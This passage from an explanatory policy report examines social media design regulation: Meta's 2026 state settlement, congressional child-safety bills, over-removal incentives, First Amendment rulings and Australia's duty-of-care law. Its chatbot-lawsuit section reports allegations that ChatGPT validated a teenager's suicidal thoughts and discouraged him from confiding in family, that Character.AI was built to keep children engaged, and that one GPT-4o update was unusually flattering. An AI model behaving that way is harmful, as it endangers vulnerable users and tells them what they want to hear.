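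Meta argued that it couldn't have misled anyone about addiction because "social media addiction" isn't a recognized psychiatric condition. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. She found that the evidence on deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of under-13 users was disputed enough to need a jury, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta also appealed on the basis of Section 230. On 10 August the appeals court dismissed that appeal and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The court held only that the appeal came too early and did not decide whether Section 230 protects Meta.

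The trial opened on 18 August. The states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that he said the company earned nothing from people who put its products down. Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, defended Meta's record.

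Meta had calculated that a loss could cost it up to $1.4 trillion, though the states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion. Such numbers are possible because consumer protection penalties can apply to each violation. A $2,500 penalty for each of 10 million teenage accounts, for example, would come to $25 billion.

On 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify, the two sides settled. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day after a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. However, many reports from that week describe approval as pending. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

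The totals in news reports differ because they include different payments. The court filing sets a maximum of $16.68 billion for the claims about young users. Adding $459 million for older privacy claims brings the total to $17.1 billion, and adding a separate deal with Texas, worth about $1 billion, brings it to roughly $18 billion. The number of states also varies. Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which Meta and the states filed together, names the 29 states in the federal case, while the wider agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join, and Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts".

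### A standard made by negotiation

The settlement looks much like a set of design rules. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must mute notifications at night and during school hours, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

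Some of these terms go beyond what the lawsuit could easily have won. In 2023, the judge had held that Section 230 blocked design claims about missing default time limits, yet Meta accepted such limits. Because Meta agreed, no court had to decide whether a state could impose them despite a free speech objection. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan similarly describes the result as a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require.

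To approve a deal like this, a judge must find that it "is fair, reasonable and equitable" and doesn't break the law or harm public policy, but not that it will work. The lawyers and technical experts had negotiated for more than two years, but no published trial shows that these particular limits improve teenagers' health.

An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of state attorneys general must both approve, will check compliance. That gives the states more control than the EU's system, in which a platform chooses its own auditor. The auditor will get access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will see only summaries. Most of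 the obligations last ten years, but the audits end after five.

The settlement changes how long teenagers can use the apps more than it changes what the apps show them. Teenagers can switch to a non-personalized feed, but the engagement-based one remains the default, and endless scrolling stays. EPIC, a privacy organization, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta can still use data about teenagers' behaviour to work out what holds their attention. EPIC also points out that many of the terms repeat features Meta already claimed to offer. Making them compulsory still has a benefit, since Meta can no longer drop them if they drive users away.

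Béjar's deeper objection is that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He wants someone independent to measure what young people experience, which would be closer to an outcome standard. A teenager could stay within the two-hour limit and still spend all of that time looking at posts about extreme dieting.

### Payments that depend on TikTok and YouTube

Meta has to pay only $12.19 billion for certain. It owes the rest if its main competitors accept similar rules and make comparable payments, and its own limits then become stricter:

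| Term | Now | If competitors join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments over ten years | $12.19 billion | $17.1 billion |

Competitors can come under the rules through a settlement, a new law that imposes equivalent duties, or verified voluntary compliance. The payment is a separate condition, and Meta puts it at about $5.3 billion, split between YouTube and TikTok (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*).

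Meta defends the clause by arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" (Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026)). This is the problem facing the two invented platforms that both give up restraint, and some evidence supports it. When researchers hid toxic posts in 2022, people spent nearly all the time they saved on other sites. The settlement also provides for a new app drawing teenagers away. The competitors' condition can lapse if an app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

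Meta agreed to pay almost $5 billion extra if other companies also showed restraint, but this does not necessarily mean it would earn more in that case. The clause also protects Meta if the others refuse, because it then keeps the money and the looser limits, while the headline figure still makes the deal look larger. Meta also faced a possible $1.4 trillion penalty, so it may have accepted terms it would never have chosen freely.

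The clause gives the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's competitors, because if YouTube and TikTok join, the states collect roughly $10 billion more, about half of it from Meta. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said they won't be satisfied until they have dealt with the whole industry, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) called the deal a 1% tax and an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube. The 1% figure is about right, because $1.7 billion a year is 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

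Supporters of a legal minimum want a rule that binds all the large platforms. But here one of those platforms helped to write the rule, and competitors with different products had no part in the negotiations. A two-hour limit may suit Instagram better than YouTube, which teenagers also use for schoolwork. The newsletter Platformer argued that Congress should decide such questions, not a "social media cartel".

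### Lawsuits over chatbots

Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies, because their own software writes the answers. They have argued instead that those answers are protected speech, or that their products didn't cause the harm.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a fictional character and had become deeply attached to it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that Character Technologies had designed the app to seem human and to keep children talking, without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product claims about the app's design. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. In January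 2026, both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its rules of use. He used GPT-4o, but he died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made it unusually flattering, so the update can't have been the cause. If the parents are right, the problem existed in a version that OpenAI had not withdrawn.

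The first lawsuit settled before either had produced a verdict, but both put pressure on the companies. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls weeks after the Raines sued. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the Meta settlement is also a warning to AI developers that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to protect children.

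States have begun to pass laws as well. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires a reminder every three hours for minors to take a break, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. An earlier draft would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part, so companies in California can still design companion apps to make adults feel guilty for saying goodbye. California's governor also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from many companion chatbots.

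### Two bills in Congress

Congress has been considering two bills on children's safety. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, H.R. 7757, in June 2026. A Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in August, but the full Senate had not voted on it by the end of September (Mackiewicz, 2026, *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’*). Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

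The main dispute is over a duty of care. KOSA would require platforms to take steps to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression, harassment and compulsive use. It would also require the most protective settings by default for users the platform knows are minors, limits on features such as autoplay, and a way to opt out of personalized recommendations. The House left the duty of care out of its bill because of concerns about free speech. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who co-sponsored KOSA, called the House bill "toothless".

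KOSA's sponsors reply that the bill targets design and gives regulators no power to sue over content or speech. But a platform worried about liability for depression may also hide posts about depression, including ones that help people. A list of default settings carries less of that risk, but would not address a harmful feature that isn't on the list.

The chambers also disagree about state law. KOSA, as introduced in 2025, would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would let states protect minors more strongly. The House bill would displace more state law. Companies prefer one national rule because following dozens of different ones is expensive, and a single rule would help small companies most. But if a weak federal rule overrides stronger state laws, states can't require more than the federal minimum, and teenagers in states with strict laws could end up with less protection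 than before.

Both bills would probably affect some platforms more than others. Mackiewicz describes a computer model of misinformation in which switching from a popularity-based feed to a chronological one made a large difference on TikTok, a modest one on Facebook and Twitter, and almost none on Reddit. This evidence comes only from a model, but it is a reason to be careful about requiring the same change on every platform.

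### What lawsuits have achieved

Lawsuits, unlike fines, can compensate people, but so far they have compensated few. The $6 million award is under appeal, and the settlement money goes to state programmes such as after-school activities and mental health services, not directly to teenagers who were harmed. Those teenagers can still bring their own claims, but the settlement gives them no right to sue if Meta breaks the agreement.

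The documents obtained through lawsuits may be more valuable than the money. Meta had to hand over internal research and messages in discovery, whereas regulators in Australia spent years asking companies questions that some didn't answer. But settling early keeps some evidence from the public. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that she would have preferred the trial to continue so that people could hear more about what Meta knew.

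Litigation is also slow. The states' case took almost three years from complaint to settlement, and some of the teenagers it was meant to protect are now adults. Regulation isn't reliably faster. The EU's case against TikTok's main app has taken about as long without a final decision, although its case over TikTok Lite was much quicker.

The new rules also apply to Meta but not to TikTok. Meta might apply the limits to teenagers in Florida for convenience, but Florida can't enforce them, and under its terms, the settlement sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. A statute would normally bind every company it covers from the same day.

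Nearly all these cases are about minors. Children's privacy has its own federal law, juries sympathize with children, and a teenager with a diagnosed illness has an injury that a court can recognize. Lawsuits over political outrage among adults have none of these advantages. After the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, South Carolina, the daughter of a murdered pastor sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's ranking had radicalized the killer by showing him racist posts that held his attention. In February 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 blocked her claim, because choosing which posts to show is what publishers do. Someone whose only complaint is that engagement-based ranking has made politics more hostile would have an even weaker case, without a personal loss like hers.

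## Whether rules on design restrict lawful speech

Most posts that make people angry online are legal, including nearly all insults, political quarrels and unfair attacks on governments. Some of the anger is justified, such as anger about police killings and corruption. A government that wants calmer feeds can't get them just by enforcing its existing speech laws.

Critics of duty-of-care laws fear that governments will suppress legal posts indirectly. They argue that platforms facing huge fines for failing to prevent vaguely defined "harm" will remove anything doubtful. *Censorship by Proxy* (Chugg, 2026) made this case a few days before Australia's law passed. A platform's software determines which posts people can find and which accounts keep an audience, so a law about that software can limit speech even if no minister orders a deletion. A small forum might ban a disputed subject or close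 its comments, and users would learn to avoid topics that get people into trouble.

Chugg adds that Australians would have little recourse if a platform hid a lawful post. Their constitution's implied freedom of political communication restricts governments, but it doesn't usually let people sue private platforms. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties shares the worry, and its *Digital Duty of Care* predicts that companies facing fines will almost inevitably remove legitimate expression.

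### The incentive to remove too much

A platform can only estimate whether a post is harmful. Suppose that leaving up a harmful post costs it $10 in expected penalties, while removing a harmless one costs it 10 cents in lost advertising and annoyed users. If *p* is the chance that a post is harmful, removing it is cheaper when:

*p* × $10 > (1 − *p*) × $0.10

This is true whenever *p* is above about 1%, so the platform would remove posts that were almost 99% likely to be harmless. The threshold depends on both costs:

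| Cost of leaving up a harmful post | Cost of removing a harmless post | The platform removes a post if its chance of being harmful is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | 9% |
| $10 | $0.10 | 1% |
| $10 | $5.10 | 34% |

In the last row, the platform also pays a $5 penalty for each wrongful removal. No government charges such a penalty, but the EU's Digital Services Act makes wrongful removals more expensive because platforms must explain their decisions, consider appeals and deal with independent dispute bodies. British platforms must consider freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, according to a UK Government policy paper. A platform can consider freedom of expression and then ignore it, so the EU's rules probably do more to change the incentive.

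The example exaggerates the pressure from a duty on a platform's systems, since a single post would rarely lead to a fine. A regulator judging the whole system can also count wrongful removals against the platform. But a company that doesn't know how many harmful posts the regulator will tolerate still has a reason to remove more posts than it needs to.

### How much lawful speech platforms have removed

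Some companies have reacted to legal risk by removing far more than the law required. In March 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA, a law that made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking and prostitution. Within days, Craigslist closed its American personal ads section, saying it couldn't take the risk.

The evidence from Germany's 2017 law on hateful posts is less clear. The law threatened fines of up to €50 million, but in the first half of 2018 YouTube removed only about 27% of the items people reported under it, and Twitter about 11%. These figures don't show how many of the removed posts were legal, though, or how many the platforms deleted under their own rules.

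In 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, asked legal experts to assess comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels. About 99% of the deleted comments in Germany were legal, but so were about 95% in Sweden, which had no law like Germany's. The researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Most deletions of legal comments therefore probably have little to do with the law.

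BBC Verify found in August 2025 that, within days of Britain's duties to protect children taking effect, X and Reddit had restricted some posts of public interest for users who hadn't proved their age. The posts were about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and a parliamentary debate on grooming gangs. But these were individual examples, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much lawful speech the British or EU duties have suppressed.

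A June 2026 ruling could increase the pressure in Europe. The EU's highest court suggested that websites should be liable for content their algorithms recommend, according to Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt. Liability for each recommended post resembles the $10 example much more than a duty to manage risk does. Masnick expects that only the largest companies could then afford to recommend anything.

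### Four rules on a scale

Supporters of regulation reply that a rule can govern how a product works without regulating what people post. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, said her bill was about "what platforms do", not what people say. Two tests of this distinction are whether someone has to read a post to apply the rule and whether the rule changes which posts people see.

| Rule | Does someone have to read the posts? | Does it change what people see? |
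|---|---|---|
| No notifications to children at night | No | Hardly |
| A switch that turns off personalised ranking | No | Only for people who use it |
| A cap on the weight of predicted replies | No | Yes, for everyone |
| An order to demote hostile posts | Yes | Yes, for everyone |

A limit on night-time notifications resembles a limit on noise from a bar in that both reduce disturbance. A teenager can still read every message in the morning. But a federal judge blocked California's limit in December 2024, partly because it left other apps free to send equally distracting notifications. A rule that covered every app would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

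The off switch leaves all posts available and lets users choose the order. A platform might still object that it has to publish a feed it wouldn't choose, as a newspaper might if the law made it print a second edition with the articles in order of arrival. But users who prefer the platform's own order can keep it.

The cap is harder to classify. In the earlier worked example, an insulting post outranked a friendly one because X's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If a law capped the reply weight at 0.5, the same as a like, the friendly post would score 0.055 and the insulting one 0.050, so their order would reverse even though the regulator had read neither post.

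But the cap would do the same to a resident's post accusing the council of hiding lead in the water, if that post drew the same reactions. If lawmakers chose the cap because they disliked angry posts, they might be regulating speech indirectly. They could make a stronger case for it by showing that predicted replies are a poor guide to what users want, because that reason doesn't depend on what a post says.

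An order to demote hostile posts regulates content, because someone has to decide what counts as hostile. Mistakes would also be common. Suppose 6% of posts are hostile, as on Bluesky, and software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag 54 hostile ones and 47 others, so almost half of the demoted posts would not be hostile. The mistakes might also affect some groups more than others. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software was up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English.

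Some laws about design would, in practice, require platforms to consider what posts say. An Arkansas law would ban algorithms and design features that could "cause" users to develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or take their own lives, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). Autoplay could keep someone awake whatever it played, but a recommendation is unlikely to cause an eating disorder unless the posts concern food or bodies.

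People disagree about which design rules restrict speech, depending on what they think a feed is. Masnick regards a recommendation as an opinion about what to look at next, so a cap on the reply weight would interfere with the platform's opinion. Others see engagement-based ranking as a machine for predicting behaviour, and to them the cap is more like a limit on a car's speed. Chugg would probably be suspicious of any rule about ranking, because every change to a platform's systems affects who gets heard.

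The off switch seems the easiest ranking rule to defend for adults, because each person chooses whether to use it. The cap could be justified if experiments showed a clear benefit, and a demotion order could be justified only for a narrow category such as threats. These are policy judgments, and the limits under American constitutional law are somewhat different.

### What American courts have decided

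The First Amendment limits how American governments can regulate speech. If a rule depends on the content of speech, the government usually needs a compelling reason and the least restrictive means of achieving its aim, so it usually loses in court. Rules that restrict speech regardless of its message face an easier test.

The leading case on feeds is *Moody v. NetChoice*. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate political posts, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in July 2024 because they hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It left open whether this also applies to algorithms that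 "respond solely to how users act online".

The Florida case continues. Masnick (2026) reported that in June 2026 the trial judge refused to rule for either side without a trial, although he thought the law was "literally impossible" to obey.

California's SB 976 raises the question that *Moody* left open. The law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. NetChoice challenged it, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform, so NetChoice couldn't settle the matter for all its members at once. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which appears to regulate design but also restricts the information minors see.

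Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own cases. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's main provisions on 5 August 2026. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to ban self-harm posts involves a value judgment. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not because its managers have judged them to be good.

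The mirror comparison fits X's ranking only partly. The ranking predicts users' behaviour, but the company chooses how much weight to give a reply and has a rule against posts that fish for replies. Epstein's team found that what X promoted had a slightly negative correlation with users' values. The feed therefore reflected those values rather poorly, but that doesn't necessarily mean it conveyed a message. The higher courts will have to decide whether a state can regulate the predictive part of a feed separately from the platform's content standards. If a few content standards protected the whole algorithm, hardly any large platform would fall into the category that *Moody* left open.

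Users' rights are also at issue in the companies' appeal. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two other organisations. They argue that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended speech, and that the law restricts this right by requiring a parent's permission. This argument wouldn't apply to an off switch that teenagers controlled themselves.

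In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking stunt to her. In August 2024 a federal appeals court reasoned that if *Moody* treats a curated feed as the platform's own expression, Section 230 doesn't cover it. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was liable. Six months later, in the Charleston case, another appeals court concluded that Section 230 does cover Facebook's ranking.

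Platforms want courts to treat a feed as their own speech under the First Amendment but as other people's speech under Section 230. States face a similar conflict. If California persuades the courts that a personalised feed only reflects users' behaviour, families will find it harder to argue, as in *Anderson*, that the feed is the platform's own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230. They could instead argue that the feed is a defective product, as parents did when they sued Snap over its speed filter.

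Courts have recently become more willing to uphold limits on minors' access. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. A year later, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick criticises that ruling for relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the harm is less clear. In October 2026 another appeals court found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional. The Florida law didn't single out a political message, as the court observed that it was as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram (MediaPost, *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules*, 2026).

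Duties to assess risk may be harder to defend in American courts than simple design rules. In August 2024 an appeals court held that California probably couldn't make companies report on and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because this required them to give opinions about lawful content. Australia, the UK and the EU rely on assessments of this kind. Compulsory warnings face a similar objection. In November 2026 NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring platforms to display the state's warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as forcing websites to speak for the government.

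### The censorship dispute in Australia

The opposition's first objections were to the September draft of Australia's bill. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* (2026), the Liberal Party warned that the communications minister could define new harms, that journalism lacked clear protection, and that companies would remove borderline posts to avoid trouble. Wells, the minister, had confirmed in an interview that she would ultimately decide what counted as a new serious harm.

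The US government also objected, saying in its submission that vague definitions of harm could become a means of "viewpoint-based censorship" and asking Australia to exempt American platforms. The Queenslander's *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws* (2026) reports this as a complaint about the off switch, but the passages it quotes are mostly objections to orders to suppress content, and they are much more persuasive against such orders than against a switch. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the switch was meant to give people control over what they see, not to give governments more authority (Jose, 2026, *US warns Australia's social media algorithm reforms risk 'facilitating censorship'*).

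The government then dropped the minister's power to define new harms and added protections for public interest journalism, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). The Point noted that the exclusions also cover content connected with court proceedings.

Critics still objected after the changes. When the bill passed in November, opposition leader Angus Taylor called it a "blank check for political censorship", according to ABC News. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and fines of up to 5% of global revenue would "push platforms to censor lawful speech".

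Taylor's phrase fitted the September draft better than the final Act, because a minister can no longer add a political opinion to the list of harms. The late deal with the Greens strengthened Brat's objection by making the maximum fine for Meta well over 100 times larger. Some definitions are still open to argument. The children's list includes promoting hostile attitudes towards women, so a cautious platform might hide a lawful post against gender quotas from teenagers, or from everyone if it isn't sure who is a teenager.

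Wells's reply is right about the off switch and the assessment of endless scrolling, because neither depends on what people say. It is much less convincing about the lists of harmful material, which may be justified but do concern content.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has overreached before. In 2024 the Commissioner ordered X to remove a Canadian activist's post attacking a transgender man's appointment to an expert panel. X blocked the post in Australia and appealed, and a tribunal overturned the order in July 2025. Bushnell (2026), in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban*, cites the Commissioner's legal defeats as a reason not to expand the regulator's powers. Those defeats also show a benefit of formal orders. Someone can challenge them, whereas a person whose post drops down the feed because a platform has become cautious may never find out.

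### What happens to justified anger

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it doesn't help. Asking victims to stay calm for the sake of a better debate can add another burden to the original wrong. A rule that demoted all angry posts would impose this burden, because it would treat a community protesting against a police killing like an account that insults strangers for money.

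Protest movements don't necessarily need engagement-based ranking. In August 2014, protests broke out in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci noticed that her Twitter feed, then reverse-chronological, was full of the news, while her ranked Facebook feed showed videos of people pouring ice water over themselves for charity. Facebook's only reaction button at the time was "like", which was an awkward way to respond to news of a killing. One person's feeds are weak evidence, but they show that ranking by engagement can bury justified anger as well as promote it.

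Protests also need coordination as well as anger. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011 and found that a 10% increase in the use of the social network VK raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK seemed to increase turnout mainly by helping people coordinate, not by spreading criticism of the government. A rule that kept groups, event pages and sharing intact might therefore leave protesters with most of what they need. However, people first have to hear about an injustice, and a post about it may depend more on ranking to reach strangers' feeds.

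A cap on the reply weight might do little harm to a protest that spreads by sharing, because angry posts in Li and Gao's data relied slightly less on replies than other posts did. Software that demotes anger would target the protest directly. Piccardi's experiment more narrowly demoted political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. An angry post about a corrupt official could avoid demotion under that rule, but one calling for the whole opposing party to be jailed might not.

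### The privacy cost of age checks

A rule that applies only to children usually means checking adults' ages too. If age-estimation software wrongly classed 2% of 20 million adults as children, 400,000 people would have to prove their age another way or accept a child's version of the service.

Collecting identity documents to check users' ages creates a risk that the documents will be stolen. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. A breach like this is worse for someone who relies on anonymity, such as a whistleblower or a person hiding from an abusive partner. Some of these people may stop posting because they fear a breach.

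In 2025 an Australian Senate committee reported "deep reservations" about making people give sensitive data to search engines and social media companies, according to Biometric Update's *Age checks for social media not ready, says Australian parliamentary committee*. The benefits of Australia's social media ban for under-16s are uncertain. The Liberal Party quotes a finding by the regulator that the share of under-16s using social media had fallen by only 4.4 percentage points three months after the ban began. That was an early result, but adults lose privacy whether or not children stay off social media.

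The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* suggests that a duty of care could protect children with less risk to privacy than age checks. That depends on how platforms comply, because a duty with stricter standards for children gives them a reason to check ages. Platforms could offer an off switch to everyone without checking ages. They could also limit night-time notifications by default for all users, but if adults could change that setting without an age check, children could too.
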